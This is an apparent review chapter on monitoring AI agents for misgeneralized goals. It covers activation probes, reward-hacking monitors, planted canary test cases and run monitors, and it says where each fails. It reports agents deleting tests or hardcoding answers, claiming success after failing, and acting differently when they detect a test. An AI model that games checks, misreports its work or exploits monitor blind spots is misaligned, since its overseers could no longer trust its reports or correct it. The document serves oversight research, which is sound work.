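A perfect lamp probe would give the same readings for an agent that follows the lamp and one that detects it but ignores it. A probe for success would also respond to failures from incompetence. Only a probe for the third target, the goal the agent is pursuing, can identify a broken proxy, and its training labels can come only from levels where the lamp and the coin are in different corridors.

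### The maze-solving network

The best evidence that a network can contain a readable goal comes from an agent known to misgeneralize. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents from Langosco and colleagues. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

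Mini and colleagues tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple model given three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent therefore seemed to have at least two goals, and its surroundings partly determined which one it pursued.

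About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used those channels, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place replacements control for the disruption that any replacement causes.

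They also manually raised a single activation out of 32,768, which often made the agent head for the matching part of the maze. This gave them only partial control. On a measure of how likely the agent was to walk straight to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 on average and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

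These edits are stronger evidence than a correlation. The cheese was always near the corner in training, so a probe fitted to training mazes could have picked up an activation that tracked the corner and only roughly matched the cheese's position. An edit changes the activation without changing the maze, so if the agent then goes somewhere else, the activation must influence its choice.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. Mini and colleagues computed how the cheese changed the activations. Subtracting this change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A successful edit is also limited evidence, since it may force the network into a state that it would never reach by itself.

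The study's results are encouraging for the first target and less so for the third. The 11 channels show where the cheese is, but the agent sometimes ignored the cheese, so an operator could not tell from them where the agent was going. The network may also have been unusually easy to read. The cheese moved a little in training, so learning to locate it was useful, whereas the coin in CoinRun never moved and was hard to find in the layer that Trinh and colleagues monitored.

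### A monitor for reward hacking

Most recent work on probes for language models concerns reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is graded.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, March 2026) describes a monitor for fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on new data. The researchers took three models of seven or eight billion parameters and trained two adapters for each. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. They trained the benign adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and the hacking adapter on *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of answers that game the stated grading method.

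The monitor then works as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations in each of the last four layers into features.
2. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces these features to a smaller set of numbers.
3. A linear classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the activations came from the hacking adapter.
4. The monitor averages the probabilities over all tokens and then over the layers. It reports a hack if the result is at least 0.5.

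Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on held-out adapters trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. They used GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as ground truth. The table gives the F1 scores, which reflect both missed hacks and false alarms.

| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
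| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |

The F1 scores look good, but they are hard to judge without knowing how common hacks were. If 80% of the answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.89. F1 also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

### Does it recognise hacking or fine-tuning?

The larger problem is that the labels recorded which adapter wrote each answer, not whether the answer was a hack, so the classifier could have learned to recognise any trace that the hacking data left in the model.

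Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic can leave traces in its activations that reveal the topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. A language model with access to the differences identified the broad topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after sending each one at most five prompts. Without the differences, it identified the topic for 39%, using up to 50 prompts. The broad fine-tuning that produces ordinary chat models left few or no traces.

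This closely matches the setup of Wilhelm and colleagues, who compared a narrow set of hacking examples with a broad set of instructions. Their monitor's average score generally rose with the share of hacking data, but that would happen whether the monitor detects hacking or only traces of fine-tuning. There is some evidence that it detects more than these traces, because Minder and colleagues found that adding unrelated data mostly removed them, and the monitor still worked when only 5% of the data were hacks. A better test would check whether a single adapter's hacks score higher than its honest answers to the same prompts.

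Jiang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with coding agents. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems, all from the same model, and had GPT-5.4 label most of them individually by whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a deleted test or an answer written directly into the code. They then measured how well each monitor ranked shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem. Their activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.987, which it could not have done by recognising the model or the problem.

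The prompts permitted the shortcuts, however. Under a neutral prompt, the model took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. A logistic regression on 22 simple features of the finished code and tests also reached 0.985, so the activations added little once the files were complete.

In the same study, the choice of label strongly affected how well monitors worked. When the agent could edit the tests, activation monitors trained to recognise any attempted shortcut detected attempts with AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.998. Monitors trained to recognise only successful shortcuts scored 0.133 to 0.650 on the same task, mostly worse than guessing. Only 333 of the 2,478 attempts in the test set had succeeded. If the training labels count failed attempts as negative, a monitor learns that a tampered test file usually belongs in the negative class. An operator who labels cases by outcome alone could make a similar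 mistake with a broken proxy, because an agent that follows the lamp still finds the coin whenever the two are in the same place.

### Editing the hacking direction

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) combined a probe with edits in coding tasks of up to 120 turns. The tests contained deliberate errors, so an honest solution could not pass. The researchers averaged the activations separately for passages where the agent was planning a hack and passages where it declined to hack, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction v.

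At each token of the agent's reasoning, they measured how far the activations h pointed along this direction and capped the result at a limit τ:

h ← h − max(0, v · h − τ) v

The formula changes nothing when the reading is below the limit. Without a limit, the agent hacked in 27% of 60 runs. Progressively stricter limits reduced this to 10%, 5%, 3% and zero. The agent still solved 72% to 77% of the original problems with correct tests, compared with 75% without a limit. The direction therefore affects the agent's behaviour.

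It is less clear what the direction represents. Passages in which the agent declined to hack often came just before it submitted a failing solution. Meek and colleagues note that pushing the agent away from hacking also pushes it towards finishing, so some of the improvement may come from the agent giving up sooner. The words most closely associated with the hacking direction included "trick" and "disguised". When the researchers pushed the model along this direction as it wrote short stories, more of the protagonists lied.

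An activation direction that represents trickery could help detect reward hacking, but it might not respond when a proxy goal stops matching the intended one. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it is doing what it did in every successful training level, not planning a workaround.

### Knowing about a proxy and pursuing it

Beigi, Jin and Huang (June 2026) came closer to separating the three targets in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests that several tricks could defeat, such as returning an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. They used a complete set of tests, held out of training, to measure whether the programs really worked.

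They built separate probes for three things:

- task correctness, or whether the model assesses if a program does what the task requires
- predicted proxy reward, or whether it predicts that the incomplete tests would accept the program
- exploit reasoning, or whether it identifies how a program could pass those tests without solving the task.

The model answered a question about each program in a fixed set, and its activations were recorded just before each answer. Two other language models then scored the answers from 0 to 5. Each probe was the average activation before high-scoring answers minus the average before low-scoring ones. On new examples, the probes' AUROCs were 0.86 for task correctness, 0.90 for predicted proxy reward and 0.85 for exploit reasoning.

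The labels limit what these figures show. For the first probe, an answer scored highly if it assessed the program clearly and specifically, whether or not the assessment was right. The probe therefore detects that the model is about to judge correctness, not that the program is correct.

Removing all three directions from the activations reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy without the flawed tests (from 61% to 59%). But the edit also made partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests without hacking less common, and ordinary failures more common. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions influence the model's general response to an evaluator.

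Another of their experiments shows why knowledge of a proxy is poor evidence that the agent is pursuing it. They continued training a model that was hacking 40% of the time, this time with the complete tests, and hacking fell to 3%. But its answers to questions about known hacks still showed all three kinds of understanding about 73% of the time, almost the same as before. An alarm based on this understanding would have kept sounding even though the model had nearly stopped hacking. The understanding did matter for later training, though. When the flawed tests returned, frequent hacking resumed after 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

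### Goals and maps in a language-model agent

An agent can also take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to separate mistaken beliefs from a lack of goal-directed behaviour. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text-based grids to a goal square. They trained probes on its activations to predict whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

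On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe correctly classified 39.1% of squares, while a small neural network used as a probe reached 75.7%. The information was present, but not in a form that a linear probe could use, so a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent a distinction. A more powerful probe's success can also mislead, because the probe may compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the activations.

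The decoded maps were blurry, but they usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Arghal and colleagues then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on its decoded map. On average, about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. Some agreement would occur by chance, because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good. The comparison could still help with monitoring, because a wrong map suggests that the likely problem is competence, while an agent that goes elsewhere despite having the right map is better explained by pursuit of a proxy.

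The agent did show some attraction to a proxy. In one set of grids, a key was useless because there was no door. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Their map probe had no category for keys, so the study does not show whether a probe could have revealed the attraction.

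Changing the activations at a single layer, at the tokens the probes had read, did not alter the agent's moves. Edits changed its moves only when the researchers made them at every layer at once, and only at certain other tokens. The map also became harder to read after the agent finished reasoning, with accuracy falling from about 75% to 60%. A probe placed just before the action could therefore miss goal information that was available earlier.

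### Do probes give earlier warning?

Many researchers hope that probes will give earlier warning than checks on the output, but the evidence is mixed.

Wilhelm and colleagues found that the timing of the hacking signal depended on the model. Llama's hacking score was highest early in its reasoning and then declined, whereas Qwen's rose towards the end. An early cut-off that suited Llama would miss much of Qwen's signal. Traces of fine-tuning could also explain Llama's high early score, though not Qwen's late rise, since Minder and colleagues found that such traces were generally clearest in the first few tokens.

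Jiang and colleagues applied their monitor to unfinished responses. The AUROC was already 0.949 when the agent had written 75% of its final turn. They point out that this does not show the warning comes before the shortcut, since the agent may already have written the line that deletes a test. If the system runs code only when the turn is complete, the warning could still arrive in time to stop the code from running.

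Meek and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that probes can warn of an action before it happens. They used the reasoning just before each tool call to predict whether the call would make a hacking edit. The highest recent probe reading predicted this better than the average reading, which suggests that readings peak briefly before the edit. These results come from about 40 runs of one model. The agent often described the hack in its reasoning before carrying it out, so a monitor that read the text might have given a similar warning.

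Beigi and colleagues report a much longer lead, but they measured it in training steps. Their exploit-reasoning probe began to respond at about step 96, and sustained hacking began at about step 164. Such a lead could help a developer decide when to stop training, but not an operator whose agent is no longer being trained. They built the probes from the model at step 200, after hacking had become common, and then applied them to earlier versions, so a developer watching the first training run would not have had them in time.

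None of these studies tested a proxy that stopped tracking the intended goal after deployment. In reward hacking, the agent often switches from doing the task to targeting the grader, and a probe may detect that switch. An agent that has always pursued the proxy makes no such switch. Its internal state may look the same before and after the proxy and the goal diverge, in which case a probe would have no early signal to detect.

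### Labels that contain the broken correlation

A probe cannot detect a distinction that the agent does not represent. Even when the agent does represent it, the probe can learn the wrong feature if its training data contain the same correlation that misled the agent.

Suppose an operator of the corridor game trains a probe to detect whether the coin is on the right. If the probe detects the lamp instead, it is 99% accurate in training levels but 50% accurate after the break. Its errors are especially harmful because whenever the agent follows the lamp into the wrong corridor, the probe indicates that the coin is there.

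Twenty levels where the lamp and the coin are in different corridors would be more than enough to expose this, because a probe that tracks the lamp would be wrong every time and one that tracks the coin would be right every time. An accuracy near 50% would suggest that the probe tracks neither. The operator could then retrain the probe on data in which all four combinations of lamp and coin are equally common. If it still did no better than chance, the operator could try other layers and a non-linear probe.

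Monitors need separate tests for new kinds of failure. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, their monitors' AUROC for detecting it was only 0.76 to 0.82. The AUROC of the version that did best in their main tests fell to 0.634 in a different coding environment.

Labels for which feature drives the action are harder to get. The maze agent sometimes chose the cheese and sometimes the corner, so a developer could train a probe on both kinds of choice. An agent that always follows the lamp provides only one kind. The developer could get examples of the other kind by training a second agent to pursue the coin, but the probe might then learn to tell the two agents apart, as the classifier of Wilhelm and colleagues may have learned to recognise an adapter. And if the agent follows the lamp in every level where following the lamp leads away from the coin, the developer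 can see from its behaviour that the proxy has broken, without a probe.

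## What can planted test cases reveal?

A level with the lamp and the coin in different corridors shows which one an agent follows. An operator may wait a long time for such a level to turn up, but can instead build one and run it as a behavioural canary, a planted test with a known right action.

Engineers also use "canary" for other things. In a canary release, a new version of a system handles a small share of real traffic, such as the ten percent that *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests, and engineers withdraw it if its results are worse. This compares average performance on real cases, so it can miss a broken proxy if the proxy and the goal diverge in few of those cases. A canary string is a unique marker that test makers put in their files so they can later tell whether a model has trained on them. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) uses its title phrase for similar markers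 in private documents, which lead a model trained on them to produce a telltale string of characters.

To detect a broken proxy, a planted test case must be a distinguishing case, one in which an agent pursuing the proxy would respond differently from an agent pursuing the intended goal. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a monitor that inserts questions such as "What is 2+2?" and compares the replies with stored ones. An agent pursuing a proxy would still answer 4, so this question would not expose it, even though the right answer is known.

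### Building one for a refund agent

Consider an invented example. An online shop trains an agent to handle refund requests. The intended goal is to pay valid claims and refuse the rest, and a claim is valid if the product developed a fault within 30 days of purchase. In nearly all the training cases, customers who insisted on a refund had valid claims, while those with invalid claims were content with an explanation. The agent therefore learned to pay whenever only a refund would satisfy the customer. To test for this, the operator can proceed as follows:

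1. Take a real case that the agent handled correctly. A customer's headphones failed after 20 days, she insists on a refund, and the agent pays.
2. Reverse the relation between the proxy and the goal with the smallest possible edit. Here the operator changes the order date so that the fault appeared after 45 days. The customer's message stays the same, word for word.
3. Write down the right action before running the case, using the shop's policy and not the judgement of a similar model. The agent should refuse.
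4. Run the case in a sandbox, a copy of the agent's working environment where the payment tool returns a normal confirmation but moves no money.
5. Score what the agent does as well as what it writes.

The last step matters because an agent can write that it cannot do something and then do it anyway, as the software company Red Hat notes in *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026). Its guide describes similar tests that run every night against live agents. Each test lists the tools the agent should use. A customer's "Hello", for example, should not trigger a web search.

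One failed canary doesn't establish that the agent is following the proxy, because an agent that miscounts days would fail it too. Running four versions of the case helps to separate these explanations:

| | Only a refund will satisfy the customer | An explanation will satisfy the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Fault after 20 days | Right action: pay. Proxy: pay | Right action: pay. Proxy: don't pay |
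| Fault after 45 days | Right action: refuse. Proxy: pay | Right action: refuse. Proxy: refuse |

An agent that follows customer satisfaction gets the top-left and bottom-right cases right and the other two wrong. An agent that has become too generous pays in all four, and one that miscounts days makes mistakes whatever the customer wants.

The shop's agent would fail the canary on its first day in service, before any real customer with an invalid claim had insisted on a refund. This is an advantage over drift tests and outcome checks, which can detect the problem only after the correlation breaks. But because a canary can fail before then, its failure does not show whether a breakdown is under way. To determine that, the operator still needs to know how often the proxy and the goal diverge in real cases.

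Canaries also test only the proxies on the watch list. Suppose the agent has also learned to trust any claim that comes with a photograph. If every canary includes a real photograph of a real fault, the results will never show this.

### How many canaries?

Language-model agents vary between runs, so one pass is weak evidence. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs.

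Suppose the agent fails a share q of canaries, and its results on different canaries are independent. It passes any one of them with probability 1 − q and all n of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one canary catches it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The operator needs about 3/q canaries for a 95% chance of detection. The exact number is 59 if q is 5% and 299 if q is 1%.

Random audits of real cases need a far larger sample to find the same fault. If customer satisfaction and validity diverge in 2% of real cases, and the agent fails 5% of those, the fault appears in one case in 1,000. An audit would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. But an audit can also reveal a proxy that nobody had listed.

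The formula overstates the chance of detecting failures when the canaries resemble each other. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested traits such as self-interest by asking language models 30 questions, each in six wordings. Answers to different wordings of the same question were correlated, which multiplied the variance of comparisons by up to three. If the variance also tripled for the refund canaries, 59 of them would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the chance of catching a 5% failure rate would fall to roughly 64%. Varying the product, the fault and the customer's argument is therefore better than rewording one complaint 59 times.

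Repeating the same planted test case helps detect only failures that occur at random. If the agent pays invalid claims only when the customer mentions a sick child, it will pass every run of a case that doesn't mention one.

A pass mark can be too lenient or too strict. Red Hat suggests running each test eight times and gives 85% as an example of a threshold, so seven correct runs are enough. That may be reasonable for checking whether an agent usually picks the right tool, but an agent that paid an invalid claim in 10% of runs would pass 81% of the time. If a perfect score were required, a sound agent that fails 1% of canaries would fail at least one of 59 about 45% of the time, so a single failure is mainly a reason to run the other three versions of that case.

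### Repeated tests of deployed models

If neither the agent nor the canaries change, rerunning the canaries mostly reproduces the first result. But many operators build their agents on a model rented from a provider, who can change the model without changing its name.

This happens fairly often. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses customers' software uses to reach a model) every hour for more than four months. They sent each endpoint a very short prompt, requested a single token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A statistical test on these probabilities pointed to more than 30 changes, including nine across one provider's 14 endpoints. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and at GPT-4.1's prices it would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint. It can't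 show whether a change matters, but an operator could use it to decide when to rerun the canaries. It works only where the provider discloses the probabilities, as providers did for 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour directly in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, holding 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience. When they retested the same ChatGPT-5 endpoint two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the programming interface as in the ChatGPT app. Canaries should therefore reach the agent the same way customers' requests do.

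A difference between two tests may also be due to chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, in which the operator measures this variation by running the same version of the model twice.

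Kaplan also found that a model's settings can hide a change. In one experiment, a model trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, answered questions about whether it would take more resources or influence than its task required. With step-by-step reasoning on, it gave the desired answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. An operator who shortens an agent's reasoning to save money should therefore run the canaries again. In a preliminary run, averaging over seven traits also hid a shift that was clear in two of them, which is a reason to report canary results separately for each proxy.

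These studies show that deployed models change and that repeated tests can detect the changes. None of them examines a broken proxy or estimates how often canaries would catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

### Why the set needs renewing

Canaries can become outdated even if the agent is retrained regularly on recent work. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model that illustrates the problem. They first trained it to imitate three policies on multiple-choice science questions, each labelled with a year. One policy answered questions labelled up to 2024 and refused later ones. The other two had cut-offs of 2025 and 2026. The first policy supplied 80% of the training examples, the second 15% and the third 5%.

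The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers, first on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026. The first round raised the 2025 policy to 81% of responses, and the second raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Each round improved accuracy on questions labelled with the year used in training. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero, although they differed from the others only in their label.

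The explanation is that training mostly selected among policies the model already had. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture,

π(y|x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x)

where πᵢ(y|x) is the probability that policy i gives answer y to question x, and wᵢ is the weight of that policy. Each weight is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), and in their idealised version training changes the number ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

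where rᵢ is the policy's average reward in training and R is the average for the whole mixture. They prove that any policy earning less than the best available reward eventually loses all its weight. Among policies tied for the best reward, those that start with more weight gain on the others. This fits the first round of training. The 2025 and 2026 policies were equally good at questions labelled 2025, but the 2025 policy started with three times the weight. Since no policy answered questions labelled 2027, choosing among them could not help with that year.

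A simpler experiment shows that training on one kind of input can even make performance worse on another. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled identical questions A or B and gave the model two policies, each of which answered questions with one label and refused those with the other. Rewarding correct answers on A raised accuracy there from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B from 40% to zero. The same pattern appeared with a 27-billion-parameter model, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

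The researchers planted these policies and the model did not pick up a proxy by itself, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. An operator whose canaries all dated from 2025 and 2026 would have seen nothing wrong after the second round. A canary labelled 2027 would have exposed the problem in advance, so it makes sense to set the sandbox's clock forward for some cases. This works for dates, but nobody can write a canary about next year's products or frauds.

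The right action in a test case can also change. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, the agent should refund the customer whose headphones failed after 45 days. Red Hat recommends reviewing test cases whenever the tools, instructions or model change, and warns that they go out of date quickly when an agent changes every week.

Replacing every canary at once would make the results hard to compare over time, because a fall in the pass rate might only mean that the new cases are harder. One solution is to keep part of the set fixed, build the rest from recent real cases, and run the old and new canaries on the same version of the agent whenever some are replaced.

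Developers should also keep canaries out of the training data, because an agent trained on them may pass without having learned the intended goal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) suggests detecting leaked answers by including a case that no agent could pass honestly, so that a perfect score is a reason to investigate.

### Agents that recognise a test

A canary is useful only if the agent would act the same way in a real case. Language models can often tell when someone is testing them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 746 records of conversations and agent runs to 12 models and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors. These figures measure what models can do when asked,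 which may be more than they do unprompted.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence. In one study, altering the activations associated with test awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. Kaplan's questions looked a lot like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others.

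An agent that has simply learned the wrong goal has no particular reason to hide it. But if its developers trained it on artificial cases with strict refund rules, it might refuse invalid claims in cases that look artificial and pay them in real ones. The opposite error is also possible. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

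Operators can't rely on an agent to mention that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of such awareness. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code differently in tests, then suppressed every detected mention of testing in their reasoning. The gap between test and real use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

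Some of this research may overstate the problem for canaries. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes responded mainly to the standard layout of benchmark questions, which a canary made from a real customer's message would not have. The canary's task also matters, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Keeping the agent's own earlier messages in the canary helps too, since Li and colleagues found that which model had written a conversation affected whether it looked like a test.

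An operator can test how realistic the canaries are by mixing them with real cases and asking a copy of the agent to tell them apart. If the AUROC is well above 0.5, the canaries need more work. A more direct check is to replay unaltered real cases in the sandbox and compare the agent's actions with what it did when real money was at stake. If they differ by more than the agent's usual variation between runs, its behaviour on canaries is a poor guide to how it treats customers.

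## What do the agent's actions and stated reasoning reveal?

Canaries cover only the cases an operator thought to build. A run monitor instead tracks the agent's ordinary work from the first step of a task to the last. Most run monitors are built on the assumption that an agent that has gone wrong will start to behave differently from one whose work is going well. This holds for many failures, but an agent that has pursued a proxy since training may behave exactly as before.

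### Adding up small deviations

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a run monitor that needs no access to the model's internals and no examples of failure:

1. Record each step as a list of numbers. These describe the text of the output and the tool results, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the action itself, such as its type and whether a tool returned an error.
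2. Train a small network on sound runs to predict each step from the ones before it.
3. In service, measure how surprising each step is by comparing the prediction error with its usual size in sound runs.
4. Add up the surprise over the run and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold θ.

The method for adding up is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ), with S₀ = 0

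Here zₜ is the standardised surprise at step t, and κ is an allowance subtracted at every step. In a sound run, z averages about zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the total back to zero. With illustrative values of κ = 0.5 and θ = 5, a run whose steps average one standard deviation above normal adds 0.5 to the total per step and reaches the threshold after about ten steps, although no single step looks alarming. A single step six standard deviations above normal would trigger the alarm immediately.

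Dubey keeps separate totals for text, uncertainty and actions, and uses the largest, because averaging them could hide a change in just one. To set the threshold θ, Dubey records the highest total reached in each of a set of sound runs kept out of training, then picks θ so that only a chosen share of those runs, such as 5%, exceed it. The false-alarm rate therefore applies to whole runs, and it may rise if the agent takes on longer tasks once deployed.

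### Abrupt and gradual changes

Dubey tested several versions of the monitor on 2,823 runs by agents built on four language models, and introduced failures at known points in many of those runs. In four of the five data sets with abrupt goal changes, the main version caught 66% to 86% of the changes. Every monitor that relied on step-by-step surprise missed slow drift. CUSUM can add up small surprises, but slow drift produces little surprise if each step follows predictably from the last.

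The monitor also needs time to detect a failure. Dubey applied it to 1,882 runs from another project, where 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. It ranked failed runs above sound ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of failures.

What counts as normal depends on the agent. When a monitor calibrated on one model was used on another with the same tasks and tools, it had an AUROC of 0.53 and raised false alarms on 75% of sound runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.89. Operators should therefore recalibrate whenever they change the model, using runs they know to be sound. If they use runs from after a breakdown, the monitor will treat the failure as normal.

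### Why a lifelong proxy-follower looks normal

The refund agent from the previous section pays whenever only a refund will satisfy the customer. In a typical sound run while the proxy holds, the agent reads an insistent message, looks up the order, issues the refund and confirms it. These steps become the monitor's baseline. When customers with invalid claims start to insist too, the agent takes the same steps in the same sequence. The purchase is 45 days old instead of 20, but this barely changes the numbers the monitor records, so the CUSUM total stays near zero while the shop pays invalid claims.

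Dubey's monitor detects when an agent changes course during a run. But when a goal-relevant correlation breaks down, the agent may continue as before even though its situation has changed, and none of Dubey's tests covers this case.

Sometimes the environment reacts in a way that the monitor can detect. In CoinRun, a run monitor might raise an alarm at the far wall, but only after the agent has missed the coin. The agent in the ask-for-help experiment also became uncertain at that point. The refund agent might never produce even a late signal, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

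Kumar and colleagues describe a real case with the same difficulty. Their desktop agent edited a document exactly as planned, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers supplied the right content, the same agent scored 0.99. Nothing irregular in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. The fault was a mistaken belief rather than a broken proxy, but with either fault the agent competently carries out the wrong plan.

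### Signs of struggle

Many failing agents show signs of trouble, but not in their final reports. In the study discussed earlier, 64 of the 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success, and in 61 of those the agent acknowledged no obstacle. The agent had an explicit option to declare failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls.

The agent acknowledged problems more openly in the reasoning it wrote during each run. Phrases such as "different approach" and "going in circles" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which accounts for part of the gap. In one run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task as done.

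CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, uses CUSUM to add up such signs of struggle. Half of its correct alarms came at least 31 steps before the end of the run. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in media-player or document tasks, where failed runs tended to end quickly and without irregularities.

A much simpler alarm that applied CUSUM only to the amount of text the agent produced caught 34% of failures, while CURA caught 41% at a similar false-alarm rate. Much of the signal therefore comes from struggling agents writing more.

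### Comparing each step with the task

A monitor can also compare the run with the assigned task instead of with the agent's past behaviour. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, do this by asking three questions at every step:

- Role: is the agent staying within the authority it was given?
- Goal: is it still pursuing the assigned objective?
- Evidence: do the task and the agent's observations support what it is doing?

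Before the run, a language model lists what the task requires and what would show that each requirement has been met. At each step, it fills in a fixed set of fields about the latest action. Ordinary code converts these fields into three deviation scores between 0 and 1, combines them into a single score uₜ, and updates a running total:

sₜ = γsₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The constant γ sets how much of the earlier total carries over. One large deviation or an accumulation of small ones can trigger an alarm.

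He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs involving desktop software, financial reports and patient records. In 81 of these, the agent left the assigned task partway through while each step still looked reasonable. With the two larger of three language models, the monitor's F1 score exceeded 93% in every domain, and it raised false alarms on at most 4.2% of sound runs. When the researchers paired sound runs with instructions for a different task, the monitor separated these mismatched pairs from correct ones with AUROCs of 0.96 or more, so it was responding to the relation between task and run, not just to unusual steps.

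This approach could catch the refund agent on its first invalid payment. The agent has authority to issue refunds, but the order date does not support this one. The monitor would need the shop's policy, though. If its only instruction were "resolve the customer's complaint", paying an insistent customer would look like success. He and colleagues ask whether a particular run has left its assigned task, which they distinguish from goal misgeneralization. They did not test agents with broken proxies.

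The monitor did much worse on 87 runs in which the agent appeared to be on task but left requirements unmet, relied on weak evidence or kept working after it had finished. The best model reached an F1 of 98% on desktop tasks, but the median across all domains and models was 18%. Desktop software often shows on screen that a task is complete. When the agent only reads documents and draws conclusions, the monitor has little to check.

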